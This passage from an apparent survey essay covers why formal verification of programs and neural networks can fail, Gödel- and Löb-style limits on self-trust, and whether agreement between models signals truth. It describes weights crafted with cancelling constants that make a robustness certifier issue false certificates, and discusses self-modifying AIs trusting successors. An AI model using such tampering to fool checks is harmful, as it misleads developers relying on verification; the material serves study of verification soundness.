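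Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary image networks tested, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the standard sizes, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search found no valid image that refuted a test image's certificate. Murray then added large constants inside the networks that cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic but amplify rounding errors on a chip. The certifier did not detect the difference, and the digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The search then refuted 24 certificates for the digit network (0.25%), 204 for one that recognises clothing (2.5%) and 370 for one that recognises objects and animals (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

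Rounding at these sizes therefore poses little risk to a developer who trained her own network, but it is a risk if she downloaded the weights from a stranger. Murray's new certifier calculates how far rounding can move the scores for any input in the range and requires a correspondingly larger lead. It rejects all the certificates that the search refuted and, on most of the networks, few of the others. Murray checked the theory behind it in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that people would run is an unverified Python program.

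Another approach verifies the network's actual code, including its rounding, with tools designed for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tried eight of these tools on 912 neural-network programs with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of the verdicts they gave were wrong.

### Bugs in the verifiers

A bug in a verifier's code can also make its results wrong, even for exact arithmetic. Such bugs are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou certified every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. People later found that these results were unsound.

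Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether verifiers are sound, using networks trained to have errors at known places. For each chosen input, they picked a nearby point and trained the network to mislabel it, while also training the network to resist the usual automated searches for errors. They kept only the errors that much stronger searches also failed to find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. A verifier that certifies an input with one of these counterexamples nearby must be wrong.

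Marabou's 2023 version issued 29 false certificates. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two other leading verifiers, issued 10 each when they split cases by neuron, and fewer when they split the input range. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version issued none, but neither could run on the transformers, where Marabou's 2023 version issued 19 of its 29 false certificates.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both used a library that mishandled pooling, a step that averages neighbouring values. The library assumed that the averaging windows never overlap, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Someone who ran both verifiers and found that they agreed would have gained no protection from this bug, which the developers have since fixed. Marabou's developers suspect a problem with an external solver but have not found the cause.

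The annual competition gives a broader picture, although its counts need careful interpretation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Verifiers earned 10 points for each correct result and lost 150 for each incorrect one. In the main track, an early prototype called Agate had 955 results marked incorrect. The other twelve together had 180 marked incorrect and about 24,100 marked correct, and five of them had no incorrect results. One of these five, Vibecheck, came second. Its developer calls it "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by prompting an AI.

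These numbers include both false certificates and cases in which a verifier reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result, apparently of the second kind, since no verifier produced a valid counterexample for that instance. Some false certificates may also have gone undetected, because the organisers can reject a certificate only if another verifier finds a counterexample. Verifiers have become better at finding counterexamples. On the competition's version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found valid ones for 45 of the 60 instances.

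Rounding complicates even the scoring of verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers required an exact violation on their own machine, they marked 62 results incorrect. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, more counterexamples counted as valid, and the number of incorrect results rose to 495, of which 437 came from a single verifier.

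Under a compromise the organisers chose in 2026, a tool that finds a counterexample violating the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 gets full points, but verifiers that certified the property keep theirs. This is fair to verifiers whose proofs are about exact numbers. But it means two contradictory answers can both count as correct, and which one holds for a user's network may depend on her hardware.

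### A compression program proved correct in Lean

In ordinary software, too, the program that runs can differ from the one that was proved correct. A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

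In April 2026 a programmer had Claude look for faults in it, as described in the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude used fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs, and ran 16 of them for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs they found no memory fault in the verified code. They did find two faults elsewhere:

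- The first was in Lean's runtime system, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. When a program requests an array of nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The total exceeds the largest number it can store and wraps around to about 23, so the program can then write far beyond the tiny block it receives. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this fault.
- The second was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. It did not compare the size given in a header with the size of the file, so a 156-byte file could make it request more memory than the computer had and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the parser.

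The post compares this with an earlier study of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Testers found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but found some in its unverified front end.

### Fetzer's argument, and proofs that nobody reads

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee how a computer behaves. People can prove properties of a program as an abstract object, because those properties follow logically from its text and the rules of its language. But when a physical machine runs the program, the result also depends on the compiler, the chip and the power supply, and people can check only by observation whether these behave as the rules describe. Fetzer thought that talk of "verifying programs" confuses the properties of the abstract program with the behavior of the machine.

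An older criticism, made by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), concerns the proofs themselves. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result in other work, which tends to expose errors. A written proof alone isn't enough. They argued that nobody does this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull, and that the proofs become outdated whenever someone changes the program.

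Proof assistants have answered much of the 1979 criticism. A kernel checks every step of lean-zip's proofs, however tedious, and can recheck them after each change. But a kernel has faults of its own, and it cannot detect a missing theorem. A person who read lean-zip file by file would have seen that the archive parser had no theorems. Testers found and reported the faults in Lean's runtime and in the pooling library. This closely resembles the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, except that it works on the tools instead of on each proof.

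Defenders of verification usually concede Fetzer's logical point but reply that a proof narrows where faults can be. If the proof is right, any failure must come from a part it does not cover or an assumption it makes, so people can concentrate their testing there. This reply implies that a thorough search will find faults only in those places. Both lean-zip faults fit this prediction, since the parser had no proof and the proof assumed that the runtime was correct.

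The lean-zip test is weaker support than it looks, though. The compression theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but fuzzers mostly supply damaged files. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, attributed the absence of memory faults to Lean's type system. The archive parser supports this explanation, because it was written in Lean without theorems and its own code had no memory faults either. The fuzzers were looking for crashes, so they would probably have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing. Fuzzing a Lean version of zlib without proofs would help show how much the proofs contributed and how much the language did.

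Neural networks are a harder case for the reply because the assumption of exact arithmetic is false on every chip, as everyone knew in advance. The proofs still helped Murray trace the failures to rounding. He could then bound the rounding error and include it in a new theorem, which assumes only that the chip follows the standard rules for rounding. Fetzer would be right to say that this is still an assumption about a physical object, but chip makers can test it. Until someone accounts for rounding in the proof, knowing where a fault could be does not remove it, and the networks with altered weights kept their false certificates.

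Some failures have causes that the proof does not cover. Suppose a verifier proves that changing every pixel of a road image by up to 1% never alters the label "stop sign", and the proof holds exactly on the car's chip. It still does not cover fog, which changes the pixels by much more than 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that many disasters happened even though each component met its requirements, because the designers had drawn the boundary of the system too narrowly. They recommend placing simpler, conventionally engineered safeguards around a learned component and trusting the component as little as possible.

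## Can a system establish its own consistency?

Kernels and verifiers can have faults, so their users also want assurance about these tools. The most convenient assurance would be a system's own proof that it is consistent. A theory that contains arithmetic can state its own consistency, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that it cannot prove this statement if it is consistent and moderately strong.

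### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that contains Q and whose axioms a machine can recognise. Write □A for the arithmetical statement that T proves A, and A → B for "if A, then B". The consistency of T, Con(T), is then the statement "not □(0 = 1)". *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives three conditions, which go back to David Hilbert, Paul Bernays and Martin Löb:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
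- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves that if □A, then □□A.

Peano arithmetic (PA) meets all three derivability conditions. The first holds because a proof of A is a finite object, so PA can verify it by calculation and derive □A, the statement that A is provable in PA. The second holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. The third has the longest proof, about a dozen pages, because it requires carrying out the argument for the first inside PA.

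Gödel's second theorem states that if T is consistent and meets these conditions, T does not prove Con(T). Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if T meets the conditions and proves □A → A, then T proves A. T can therefore prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only when it can prove A anyway.

To prove Löb's theorem, suppose that T proves □A → A. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → A. If T proved S, it would also prove □S, and A would follow from the two. The three conditions allow this argument to be formalized in T, so T proves □S → □A. Together with the assumption, this gives □S → A, which is equivalent to S. T therefore proves S, so it proves □S, and from □S → A it derives A.

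Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Since T refutes 0 = 1, T proves that Con(T) is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

### What a self-proof would be worth

Even without Gödel's theorem, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to believe that the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory can also prove its own consistency. If the theory meets Löb's conditions, such a proof would show that it is inconsistent.

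A consistent theory can also prove that it is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, PA + ¬Con(PA) is an example. It has an axiom stating that PA is inconsistent, and because it contains PA, any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not stop a learned system from correctly reporting that its answers are consistent, because the system's assertions need not be closed under logical consequence or satisfy Löb's conditions. For example, an assistant that asserted only "I never contradict myself" would be correct.

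A learned system's claim to be consistent is evidence only if consistent systems are more likely to make it than inconsistent ones. Suppose that half of all program assistants contradict themselves, but training has taught every one of them to claim consistency. A developer who hears the claim should still think the chance of contradictions is 50%. If 90% of the consistent assistants made the claim and only 30% of the others did, it would raise the probability that an assistant is consistent from 50% to 75%. But someone would have to test many assistants to learn those percentages, so the developer would be relying on those tests as well as on the assistant's word.

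### Proofs from another theory

A different theory can prove T consistent. Set theory proves that PA is consistent, but this does little to reassure someone who doubts PA, because set theory includes everything PA proves and assumes much more. A weaker theory than T cannot prove Con(T), which defeated Hilbert's programme.

Gerhard Gentzen found a more informative proof of PA's consistency in 1936. It works like the ranking functions used to prove that loops halt. Gentzen described a procedure that turns any PA derivation of a contradiction into another such derivation. He assigned each derivation an ordinal, a generalised number that may be infinite, and the procedure lowers this ordinal at every step. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, PA has no derivation of a contradiction.

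The ordinals in this proof are built from the first infinite ordinal, ω, by addition, multiplication and exponentiation, as in ω^ω + 5, and all lie below an ordinal called ε₀. Apart from the principle that no sequence of these ordinals decreases forever, Gentzen needed only finitary reasoning. His theory proves Con(PA), which PA doesn't, but it lacks PA's induction for complicated properties, so it isn't simply stronger than PA. Someone who doubts that kind of induction but finds the principle about ordinals convincing gains a reason to believe that PA is consistent.

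### Reflection principles

People who already trust T can express that trust by adding axioms to T. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) describe two ways to do this in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*. Local reflection adds the axiom "if T proves A, then A" for every sentence A. Uniform reflection is stronger and adds the axiom "for every number x, if T proves A(x), then A(x)" for every formula A(x). When restricted to Π1 statements, both are equivalent to Con(T), which fits the earlier result that consistency guarantees the truth of Π1 theorems.

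The enlarged theory proves that T is consistent, but if it is consistent itself, it cannot prove its own consistency. One can add reflection for the new theory, then for the next, and so on indefinitely, but the same limit applies at every stage.

Some philosophers hold that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to reflection for it. Łełyk and Nicolai derive this from two assumptions. First, if a fast procedure can convert every proof in one theory into a proof in another, then anyone who accepts the second theory has all the commitments of the first. Second, if a weak theory proves that every numerical instance of a formula is an axiom, then anyone who accepts the axioms is committed to the statement that the formula holds for all numbers.

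They then add to T an axiom of the form "if y encodes a proof of A(x) in T, then A(x)" for each pair of numbers x and y. T already proves each of these axioms, because either y encodes such a proof and T proves A(x), or y doesn't and T can verify that. The new axioms therefore don't let T prove anything new, but generalizing them to all x and y gives uniform reflection. A critic can reject the second assumption, because accepting each instance of a claim is weaker than accepting that it holds for all numbers.

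Adding reflection for a theory is also only as justified as our trust in that theory. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it proves 0 = 1. With reflection added, the extended theory proves 0 = 1 itself and is therefore inconsistent.

### Willard's self-verifying theories

The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. They don't satisfy the conditions of Gödel's theorem. In one family, the theories prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two have a product. Their consistency statement covers only proofs in a restricted format called semantic tableaux.

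Products matter because of the way numbers encode proofs. In the coding that Łełyk and Nicolai describe, joining two strings produces a code about as large as the product of the two original codes. A theory that cannot prove that any two numbers have a product therefore cannot use this coding to show that two proofs always combine into a longer one.

Willard's theories can still include all the Π1 theorems of PA, suitably translated, so they can prove many programs safe. But they cannot prove that a program for multiplying two numbers always returns an answer, even though it obviously does.

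Willard's self-verifying theories can prove their own consistency in one line, because each includes an axiom stating that the theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Willard used self-reference to write this axiom. The hard part was proving, from outside the theory, that the axiom does not create a contradiction. That outside proof gives a user reason to trust the theory, while the one-line proof inside it does not.

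### A machine that may act only on verified truths

An inability to prove one's own soundness can have practical consequences. Suppose a machine reasons in a theory S, and its designers allow it to install a program only after it has verified that the program never writes outside its buffer. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes four situations in which a machine of this kind cannot act, although it seems entitled to:

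- Its assistant, which also reasons in S, reports a proof that the program is safe. The machine can infer that S proves the claim but not that the claim is true, so it must check the whole proof itself.
- It proves that S contains a proof of safety, but that proof is too long to write out.
- It proves that for every input n, S proves the program safe on n. It still cannot infer that the program is safe on every input.
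- It proves that either the program is safe or S proves that it is safe, but it cannot prove either alternative separately.

The designers could let the machine act on "S proves A" whenever it may act on A. This would deal with the assistant's report and the overlong proof, but not with the other two cases.

Choosing a better S would not help either. For every number g, S proves that S proves that g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. If g encodes no such proof, S can confirm this by calculation, and if g does encode one, S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could always infer a general statement from "S proves each instance", it would prove its own consistency.

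Weaver's solution adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. The theory uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the axioms do not allow the further step to the claim that the theory is consistent. If the designers let the machine act on "A is assertible", it can act in all four situations.

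This solution depends on S being sound, which the designers have to judge for themselves. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough, because if S is PA + ¬Con(PA), the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. It then also proves that every statement is assertible, so the machine could install any program.

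### Proving a successor sound or relying on it

Trust is harder to justify when the assistant may act for itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on this problem. Suppose a machine builds a successor that acts only after proving in the theory S that its action will achieve a goal. To trust the successor, the machine must show in advance that whatever the successor proves will be true. Löb's theorem prevents it from showing this within S, although it may be able to do so for a successor that uses a weaker theory. If every machine required such a proof, each generation would have to reason in a weaker theory than the one before.

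Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around this, and Weaver, who found a third, concedes that all three have a "nonstandard flavor". Weaver's machines all use the same theory, which has constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 more than the next. No whole numbers can satisfy this, because a sequence of whole numbers cannot decrease forever. Like PA with an added constant that differs from every number, the theory can still be consistent, but it is ω-inconsistent.

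In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano argues that a machine doesn't need to prove its own consistency. He points out that people trust their own reasoning because they have observed how well it works. A machine could treat its own judgement, or a successor's, as it would a wise colleague's, taking it as strong evidence but overruling it if new information showed it was wrong. The machine could also watch a successor at work before relying on it.

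People who favour formal proofs reply that small risks add up over many changes. If a machine makes a million independent changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Christiano expects far fewer changes, because ten improvements of 30% each would multiply a system's efficiency more than thirteenfold, and by then the system will have replaced most of the earlier design work. With ten changes and a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one failure is a little under 10%. Whether observation can give enough confidence therefore depends on how many changes there are and how serious a failure would be.

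*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the same problem, proposes that a machine should believe that S is sound, but hold this belief outside S. It would then accept any proof in S, whoever supplied it. A commenter objects that if this belief affects what the machine does, the machine is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory, whose soundness it has not established. The objection is correct, but it matters less if the successor only supplies proofs in S. A developer who installs a program because Lean's kernel has accepted a proof similarly trusts Lean without proving in Lean that Lean is sound.

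A machine can sometimes prove that replacing its verifier will add no false theorems, without proving that either the old verifier or the new one is sound. The reply to Christiano in *trustworthy automated philosophy* discusses replacing a verifier with one that outputs only theorems the old one would have output. The new verifier may still repeat the old one's mistakes.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

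In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan use a Gödelian argument to prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, even by chance, though it may abstain. A group of people trusts it if each of them assumes that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

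For the proof, let A be a system that judges whether programs halt on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that receives another program P and a record of A's run on P. G checks the record step by step. If the record is genuine and A concluded that P always halts, G runs P on the same pair of inputs and returns an output different from P's. Otherwise G halts.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only after A has correctly concluded that P always halts. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G always halts, but an accurate A can never reach that conclusion itself. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of A's run. G would then run itself on the same inputs and have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible.

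Retraining A to recognise G does not help, because the new version of A has its own G. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any N, there is a program that does not halt within N steps, and a person who trusts A can give a short proof of this. A must either run for almost N steps or abstain from answering.

A critic can object to requiring zero errors, because a system that is wrong about G but right about every program users send it would be perfectly reliable in use, yet would not count as accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan relax the requirement by letting a system's probabilities be off by up to 0.25. They show that a system that meets this weaker condition and always halts must still abstain on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99. But the weaker condition must hold for every possible program, so it is still much stricter than requiring good average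 performance on the programs people use.

One can also challenge the premise that trust is an outright assumption. The human's proof that G halts assumes that A is accurate, but she may only have tested this. If she is 99% confident that A is accurate, she has good reason to believe that G halts, but not a proof. Solving G also takes no special human ability, because a second AI system that assumes A is accurate can give the same proof. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to show that human reasoning is strictly superior.

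### The consistent reasoning paradox

In that theorem, the system stays accurate by abstaining. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) examines systems that always answer. It defines "consistent reasoning" as giving a correct answer to every sentence that describes the same problem, which is a stronger requirement than answer stability.

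One example is the problem of dividing a patient's time between two treatments, which deliver doses at rates a₁ and a₂, so that she receives a total dose of 1 as quickly as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the solution is two seconds of the second treatment. If the rates are equal, every division that gives the full dose takes the same time.

Each rate may be given as a program that computes it to any desired precision. Many programs compute the same rate, so each problem has many descriptions. Only one problem in the collection is a tie, where the two rates are equal. If a system has to handle only one description of each problem, it can store an answer for the tie and, for every other problem, compute digits until the two rates differ. But if it must accept every description, it cannot always recognise the tie, because two rates may agree for a million digits and then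 differ.

If a system always answers, a question containing its own code can make it answer wrongly. In a simplified example, the question includes a program for a₂ that runs the system on that same question. Until the system answers, the program gives a₂ the same digits as a₁. It then changes a distant digit so that a division other than the one the system chose is slightly faster, which makes the system's answer wrong. Bastounis and colleagues also construct failing questions that contain the system's own code, and they prove that any system that accepts every description and always answers will be wrong infinitely often.

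A separate checker cannot catch all these errors, even with a correct solution for comparison, because a tie has many correct solutions. Nor can any randomised checker be right with probability above 1/2 on every input. A system can also answer some questions correctly even though no system can prove the answers correct.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy system must be able to return "I don't know". They show that such a system can be built for these problems. Given a time limit, it returns either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem except the tie.

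The easiest premise to reject is therefore that the system always answers. A critic can also question the standard of correctness. If two treatments' rates first differ at the millionth digit, a patient given the slower one loses no measurable time. The questions on which the system fails may also be very long. In MATLAB, the questions guaranteed to cause a failure are at most about 3,300 characters longer than the system's own program. For a model with 100 billion two-byte parameters, such a question could be about 200 gigabytes long, although shorter questions may also cause failures.

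Bastounis and colleagues argue that a human-level system must accept questions of any length, because a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of "00…01" no matter how many zeros it had. But finding the last digit is far easier than working out what an arbitrary program computes, and people cannot always do that either.

### Penrose's robots

The mathematician Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that no computer can match human mathematical understanding. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he imagined robots that learn mathematics from teachers and from experience, and that mark the assertions they consider unassailable. Because computation produces these assertions, some formal system F generates all of them. If the robots knew this and were certain that their marked assertions were true, they would conclude that F is sound and that its Gödel sentence is true. They would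 then mark that sentence too. But F cannot prove its Gödel sentence if it is sound, so the assumptions contradict one another. Penrose thought human mathematicians can see that their own reasoning is sound, and he concluded that this reasoning is not computational.

The main reply is that being sound differs from knowing that one is sound. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, applies this distinction to a mathematician whose reasoning is described by F. The argument shows only that if he is sound and knows that F describes his reasoning, he cannot also be certain that F is sound. He may be sound but unable to establish it, and so may the robots. A limit on what they can know about themselves is therefore not evidence that they make mistakes.

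McCullough illustrates this with a device that reads a person's beliefs and lights a lamp marked "yes" or "no" to match. A scientist asks the person, "Will the 'no' lamp light?" If he believes it will not, the "no" lamp lights, and he is wrong. If he believes it will, the "yes" lamp lights instead, and he is also wrong. He can avoid error only by having no belief about it, and thinking harder would not help. The example does not depend on whether his brain works like a computer.

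Penrose's argument requires rules that are "knowably sound". According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he claimed that mathematicians would eventually discover any error in such rules. But the shortest proof of a contradiction could be too long for anyone to write down. Penrose later revised his argument. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) calls the new version the most sophisticated of its kind, but attributes such arguments to misinterpretations of Gödel's theorem.

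People can avoid Penrose's contradiction if they don't know which formal system, if any, describes their reasoning. A learned system may not be able to avoid it this way, because its developers can give it a copy of its own weights and code. If the system is sound and draws the consequences of what it accepts, as Penrose's robots do, it still could not establish its own soundness. Its developers could look for evidence of soundness in its record on problems whose answers they can check.

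## Does consistency make truth more likely?

Developers can check a learned system's record only on problems whose answers someone already knows. For other problems, people often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right, whether one system gives the same answer ten times or two systems give the same answer. The strength of this evidence depends on why the answers agree.

### The argument from agreement

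The argument has three premises:

- A question has one right answer, so all right answers to it coincide.
- Independent errors scatter over many wrong answers, so they rarely coincide.
- These answers coincide.

The answers are therefore probably right.

Suppose a question has ten options, and a system picks the right one 60% of the time and otherwise is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong ones. Two independent answers are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They are both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but two wrong answers match only one time in nine, so the probability that they agree on a wrong answer is 0.16/9, or about 0.018. If the two answers agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.018), or about 95%.

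Now suppose that in half of all pairs both answers come from the same source, such as a web page, so the second always repeats the first. These pairs always agree, and they are right 60% of the time. Over all pairs, 69% agree and 48% agree on the right answer, so an answer that both give is right about 70% of the time. If every pair shares a source, an answer that both give is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single answer.

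The number of possible answers also matters. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always agree. If two independent answers are each right 60% of the time, then when they agree, they are right only 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the time. Many questions for the program assistant, such as "does this program halt?", are yes-or-no questions.

Agreement can even be evidence against an answer. If a system is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, two answers that agree are right only 31% of the time. Taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this happens to small models on hard science problems. In its tests, agreement among the first few samples did not show which problems would benefit from a vote.

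### How independent the errors are

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that when models answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

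*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions with three wrong options, where random errors would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same developer tend to share more errors, and so do more accurate models. As models improve, they may therefore share more of their remaining errors.

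Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of independence. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept 4% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, they both accept 8.8%.

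The team tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that up to 37% of the claims both models in a pair accepted were false. They also trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to label claims true or false. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Someone choosing a second model as a checker should therefore look at its accuracy first, and not assume that its errors are independent because it comes from a different developer.

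### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers debated whether agreement is evidence of truth long before language models existed. In 1946, C. I. Lewis considered witnesses who are individually unreliable but independently tell the same story, and wrote that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". He added that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence is enough, even if no single report has any credibility on its own.

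On the usual definitions, Lewis was right. If a report is worthless by itself, the witness is equally likely to make it whether it is true or false. If the reports are also independent once the facts are fixed, any pair of them is also equally likely either way, so hearing both doesn't change the probability that they are true. In the ten-option example, a worthless system is right 10% of the time. Two such systems both choose the right answer with probability 0.01 and the same wrong answer with probability 0.81/9 = 0.09, so they are right 10% of the time when they agree.

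The result depends on this strict definition of independence. Michael Huemer first argued for the result in 1997 but later rejected the definition. Suppose two systems answer questions with ten options each, and there is a 10% chance that both learned from good data and are always right. Otherwise both are always wrong, and each picks a wrong option at random. Either system alone is right 10% of the time, which is no better than chance. But they agree on the right answer with probability 0.1 and on a wrong one with probability 0.9/9 = 0.1, so an answer they agree on is right half the time. Agreement makes the answer more likely to be right because it is evidence that both systems learned from good data. BonJour's claim can therefore hold if the witnesses' reliability has a common cause but their errors do not.

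### Does a more coherent story have a better chance of being true?

Different statements can also support one another, as when one witness places a suspect at the scene and another has seen him with a gun. Philosophers call this mutual support "coherence" too, though it is different from obeying the laws of probability. Mutual support clearly does not guarantee truth. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a well-composed novel can be more coherent than reality.

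Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less probable. In their example, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. This explains the conflict, so the detective's beliefs fit together better. Yet the enlarged set is less likely to be true as a whole, because it contains all the old beliefs and one more that could be false.

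In *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, Trenton Merricks replies that having true beliefs is a different goal from having a set of beliefs with no false ones. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson raised another objection, that the detective has also received new evidence. In the encyclopedia's example, one informant reports that an animal called Tweety is a bird, a second that Tweety cannot fly, and a third that Tweety is a penguin, which makes the first two reports fit together.

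Suppose Tweety is one of 100 pets: 48 birds that fly, one penguin, one ostrich and 50 cats. "Tweety is a bird that cannot fly" has an initial probability of 2%, and "Tweety is a bird that cannot fly and is a penguin" has 1%. Suppose also that each informant makes their report with probability 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false, independently of the others. The smaller set of claims has a probability of about 8% after the first two reports, and the larger set has about 14% after the third. The detective's beliefs can likewise become more probable as they grow. But the increase comes from the third report. Given all three reports, the smaller set has a probability of about 17%, so it is still safer to believe.

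A fairer comparison is between two sets of statements from equally reliable sources, to see whether the more coherent set is also more probable. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that no measure of coherence can guarantee this if it ranks every pair of sets and depends only on the probabilities of the statements. They use two sets of three statements each, with these probabilities before any reports:

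| | None false | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Three independent, equally reliable sources then report the three statements in a set. Let x be the probability that a source reports a statement if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if it is true. If aᵢ is the initial chance that exactly i statements are false, the probability that all three are true is

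a₀/(a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

With fairly reliable sources (x = 0.1), the first set has a probability of 0.61 and the second 0.65. With less reliable sources (x = 0.5), the first has 0.17 and the second 0.15. Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so the chance that exactly one statement is false matters most, and it is higher for the first set. Poor sources make two mistakes more often, so the second set's 70% chance of having exactly two false statements has a larger effect. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable than the other at some level of reliability.

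Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 with only two witnesses, who say the same thing. He fixed the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable and varied how probable their statement was beforehand. Any measure that gives different scores in such cases will sometimes give the higher score to the less probable report.

These theorems show that a more coherent set is not guaranteed to be more probable, though it may still tend to be. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the well-known measures, the more coherent set is also the more probable one in most cases. Bovens and Hartmann doubt that every two sets have a definite ranking by coherence. The theorems mean that a coherence score cannot replace information about how reliable two learned systems are when comparing their answers.

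### Stability and accuracy across models

Most researchers who compare consistency with accuracy in language models measure answer stability, not logical consistency. They repeat a question, reword it or add text around it, and check whether the answer changes.

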